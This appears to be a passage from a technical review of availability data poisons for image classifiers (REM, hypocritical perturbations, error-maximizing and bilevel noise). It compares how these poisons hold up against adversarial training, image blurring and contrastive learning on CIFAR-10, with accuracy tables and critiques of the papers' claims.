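REM is slightly weaker than its rivals under ordinary training but far stronger once the victim uses some adversarial training. The error-maximizing poison, which again came from an ordinarily trained crafting model, loses nearly all its effect under even slight adversarial training: a budget of 1/255 brought natural accuracy back to 92.16%.

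When the attacker poisons only part of the data, the result depends on the defense budget. With a fifth of CIFAR-10 clean and an attack budget of 8/255, a victim training with a defense budget of 2/255 gained nothing from the REM images, reaching 82.98% natural accuracy with them and 83.37% from the clean fifth alone. At 4/255, adding them raised natural accuracy from 79.41% to 88.09%. REM therefore passes the test Fowl and colleagues proposed when the defense budget is a quarter of the attack budget, but fails it when the defense budget is half.

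REM noise does not transfer equally well to all networks. When the defense budget was half the attack budget, accuracy fell to 40.65% for ResNet-50 and 65.23% for VGG-16, but DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, two points below its result on clean data. Fu and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 may be poorly suited to adversarial training. However, the same architecture had resisted the random class-wide patterns of 2021, while hypocritical perturbations lowered its robust accuracy about as much as other networks'. Another possibility, then, is that REM depends partly on artificial patterns that DenseNet-121 tends not to learn.

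### REM and hypocritical perturbations at equal budgets

REM's designers measured natural accuracy and used defense budgets of at most half the attack budget. Tao and colleagues noticed that REM's crafting model is in effect an adversarially trained network, much like their own, and suspected that REM's noise would also lower robust accuracy. They ran the published REM code with its default settings and compared the two poisons with attack and defense budgets both set to 8/255. Because REM already used EOT, they added it to their own method for the comparison.

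The results are percentages averaged over three runs on CIFAR-10. CW is an iterative attack that uses a different loss function from PGD's.

| Training set | Natural | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack | Minutes to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17 | 56.63 | 50.63 | 49.37 | 46.99 | – |
| REM | 85.63 | 42.86 | 35.40 | 35.24 | 33.09 | 1,350.5 |
| Hypocritical, with EOT | 87.60 | 45.00 | 34.89 | 36.28 | 32.79 | 35.8 |

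At equal budgets, REM has much the same effect as hypocritical perturbations. It raises natural accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers robust accuracy by about 14. An owner who published images with this noise to keep others from training an accurate classifier would instead help anyone who trained adversarially at 8/255 to get higher natural accuracy.

Tao and colleagues call their method "reliably more effective" than REM because it leaves lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The figures do not support this claim. The difference is 0.30 points, and the standard deviations across three runs each are 0.24 for REM and 0.37 for hypocritical perturbations. This gives the difference a standard error of about 0.25 points, so chance could easily produce it. REM also left lower accuracy under FGSM and CW.

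The tie also depends on EOT. Without it, hypocritical perturbations left an AutoAttack accuracy of 35.44%, more than two points above REM. The comparison favors the hypocritical method in one respect, because its inventors had tuned the crafting budget for this test, while REM's default settings came from a paper with a different goal, so REM might win if it were tuned too.

REM took 38 times as long as hypocritical perturbations, and nearly all of that time went into training the crafting model, which took 1,252.4 minutes against 18.5. At equal budgets, a briefly trained, fixed crafting model lowers robust accuracy about as much as the three-level optimization.

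That conclusion does not extend to larger attack budgets, where REM can lower natural accuracy drastically. The Gaussian model gives no reason to expect the same from hypocritical perturbations. The measurements roughly fit the limit given in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, a defense budget of half the attack budget. However, the effect is still large at exactly half, where natural accuracy was 48.16% and 36.37% in the two cases tested, and is gone by the time the budgets are equal.

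### Blurring the images first

A victim can try to damage the noise before training starts. Fu and colleagues passed poisoned images through three common low-pass filters, which smooth out fine detail, and then ran adversarial training on the filtered images. The filters replace each pixel with the mean, the median or a Gaussian-weighted average of the 3-by-3 block around it. The table gives natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with an attack budget of 16/255 and a defense budget of 8/255.

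| Filter | Clean | Error-maximizing | Bilevel noise | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.79 | 82.56 | 64.71 | 36.37 |
| Mean | 74.74 | 72.98 | 73.42 | 68.70 |
| Median | 78.34 | 76.66 | 74.02 | 62.14 |
| Gaussian | 77.30 | 75.98 | 73.84 | 68.19 |

Filtering substantially raises the victim's accuracy on REM images and takes almost no computing time, but only when combined with a fairly large defense budget. At 4/255, the best filter raised natural accuracy from 28.31% to 40.32%, while at 2/255 the filters changed accuracy by about two points. Using the filter on clean images would lower accuracy by 6 to 10 points.

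In the closest test on hypocritical perturbations, Tao's group used Gaussian smoothing and recovered about 40% of the lost AutoAttack accuracy. Blurring partly countered both poisons, but the two results measure different things at different budgets, so they do not show which poison better withstands it.

### A test in which the test images were poisoned too

Wang and colleagues wrote *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) to explain the generalization gap, the difference between robust performance on training images and on new ones. They did not invent any of these poisons, and they are a different group from the one behind inducing noise. "Stability" in their title refers to how much a trained model changes when one training example changes, and is unrelated to stability attacks.

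Suppose someone replaces a single training example with a fresh one and trains again. If the expected worst-case loss on the fresh example changes by at most some amount, a known theorem says that the generalization gap is no larger than that amount. Earlier versions of this analysis took the worst case over all possible datasets, so their bounds stay the same whether or not the data is poisoned. The 2024 version averages over the data distribution. For convex losses and one pass through the data, its bound is of order

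$$\kappa\alpha GT+\frac{\alpha\sigma GT+\alpha\sqrt{\kappa}\,G^{1.5}\,T+G\sqrt{\alpha rT}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $T$ the number of training steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $G$ a limit on how fast the loss can change with the model's parameters. The constant $\kappa$ is proportional to the defense budget. A poison can change $\sigma$, which measures how much the gradients differ between examples, and $r$, the amount by which the starting model's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable one.

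So poisoning the data can change the bound, but in the convex case the bound explains little. Its first term does not contain $\sigma$ or $r$, and over a full pass, where $T=n$, that term grows with the size of the dataset while the terms a poison can alter do not. The bound for non-convex losses depends more strongly on the data, but it assumes smooth activation functions, and the ResNet-18 in the experiments has the usual non-smooth ones. Wang and colleagues list this as further work.

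Their experiments used five poisons: hypocritical perturbations, REM, bilevel noise, an error-maximizing poison and class-wide random noise. The theory concerns a model trained and tested on the same altered distribution, so they poisoned the CIFAR-10 test images as well as the training images. For the four optimized poisons, they made the two sets match by training the crafting models on the training and test images combined.

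This makes the experiment a poor check on the January 2022 results, which came from clean test images. The shared crafting model also makes it harder to measure the gap between training and test accuracy. A network trained on the test images probably fits them about as well as the training images, so its noise will be about equally effective on both, which alone could narrow the gap. A real poisoner would not have the victim's test images, and noise made for images the network was not trained on might be less effective.

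All four optimized poisons had the same advantage, so it does not obviously favor hypocritical perturbations over the others. Wang and colleagues report that bilevel noise, hypocritical perturbations and REM all narrowed the gap. Bilevel noise probably did so because the attack budget was twice the defense budget. A more direct test of the earlier results would be to craft the noise from the training images alone, train victims at several defense budgets and attack them on clean test images.

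### Training without the labels

An unauthorized trainer can also get around a poison by learning from the images without their labels. In contrastive learning, the network sees two versions of each image, with the crop, colors and orientation changed at random and the color sometimes removed. It learns to produce similar features for the two versions and different features for different images. The trainer then fits a linear classifier to those features, and only this last step uses labels.

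In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), Wang and colleagues tried existing poisons against SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. (Two of the three authors also wrote the stability analysis, so the two papers are not independent.) They poisoned all of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and used the poisoned images for both steps. The accuracies are for clean test images.

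| Training set | Natural accuracy with SimCLR |
|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3% |
| Bilevel error-minimizing noise | 89.0% |
| REM | 88.6% |
| Entangled-feature poison | 87.5% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 86.9% |
| NTGA | 86.9% |
| DeepConfuse | 86.1% |
| Error-maximizing, chosen wrong class | 48.4% |
| Error-maximizing, any wrong class | 41.5% |

Wen and colleagues (2023) designed the entangled-feature poison to withstand adversarial training by making the classes overlap. It has little effect here, as do all the other poisons in the table except the two error-maximizing ones. Hypocritical perturbations lower accuracy by 4.4 points.

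Wang and colleagues link these results to how much a poison changes the features the network extracts. They compared clean and poisoned images on alignment, the average distance between the features of two versions of the same image, and uniformity, how evenly the features of different images spread out. Hypocritical perturbations changed alignment by 0.11 and uniformity by 0.13, while the untargeted error-maximizing poison changed them by 0.17 and 0.77. Across 16 poisons, larger changes went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.82 for alignment and −0.88 for uniformity. If clean and poisoned images have similar features, a classifier fitted to the poisoned ones also works on the clean ones.

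This fits the view that hypocritical perturbations exaggerate features of the correct class. A network that groups the perturbed images by similarity would still put airplanes with airplanes. An error-maximizing poison adds features of another class, which could mislead the grouping even without labels. The correlations are not enough to confirm this explanation, because they do not show which features changed.

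The same paper improves two older poisons by using the strong contrastive alterations while crafting the noise. One of its side experiments, which switched on one kind of alteration at a time, is also relevant to grayscale as a defense. For bilevel noise, adding only grayscale conversion lowered the victim's SimCLR accuracy from 83.5% to 58.7%. For the error-maximizing poison, it made almost no difference (52.3% and 52.0%). Ordinary bilevel noise therefore seems to rely on color patterns that disappear in grayscale, and it becomes much stronger when the poisoner cannot use them. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, citing *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), a paper on compressing images as a defense. The experiment did not include hypocritical perturbations. If they strengthen the shapes and textures of real objects, grayscale should weaken them less than it weakens bilevel noise,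 but that is a guess.

Fixed crafting models have remained competitive for making poisons that raise the loss. Self-ensemble protection, one poison in the comparison, uses error-maximizing noise computed from several checkpoints of a single training run. Models trained on the poisoned data reached 2.3% accuracy with ordinary training and 37.3% with SimCLR.

### The best a trainer can do with each poison

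Wang and colleagues argue that an owner should judge a poison by the training method that works best against it, because a determined trainer will try several. They applied this standard to ordinary and contrastive learning. The next table adds adversarial training. Its results come from Tao and colleagues, except the result for REM under ordinary training, which comes from Fu and colleagues. The attack budget for every poison and the defense budget for PGD-AT are 8/255. The figures are natural accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

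| Poison | Ordinary training | SimCLR | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximizing | 8.60 | 41.5 to 48.4 | 77.35 |
| NTGA | 11.15 | 86.9 | 82.99 |
| DeepConfuse | 17.22 | 86.1 | 81.25 |
| Bilevel noise | 22.72 | 89.0 | 83.67 |
| REM | 27.09 | 88.6 | 85.63 |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 75.92 | 86.9 | 88.07 |

The columns come from different laboratories, so differences of a few points between them mean little. Against every poison, at least one training method reaches an accuracy above 77%. The error-maximizing poison protects the data best, and it is the only one that contrastive learning does not easily overcome. Against each of the other five, the best method reaches between 86% and 89% accuracy.

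Hypocritical perturbations have no advantage in this table for an owner who wants to keep natural accuracy low. But they and REM are the only listed poisons that substantially lower robust accuracy at equal budgets.
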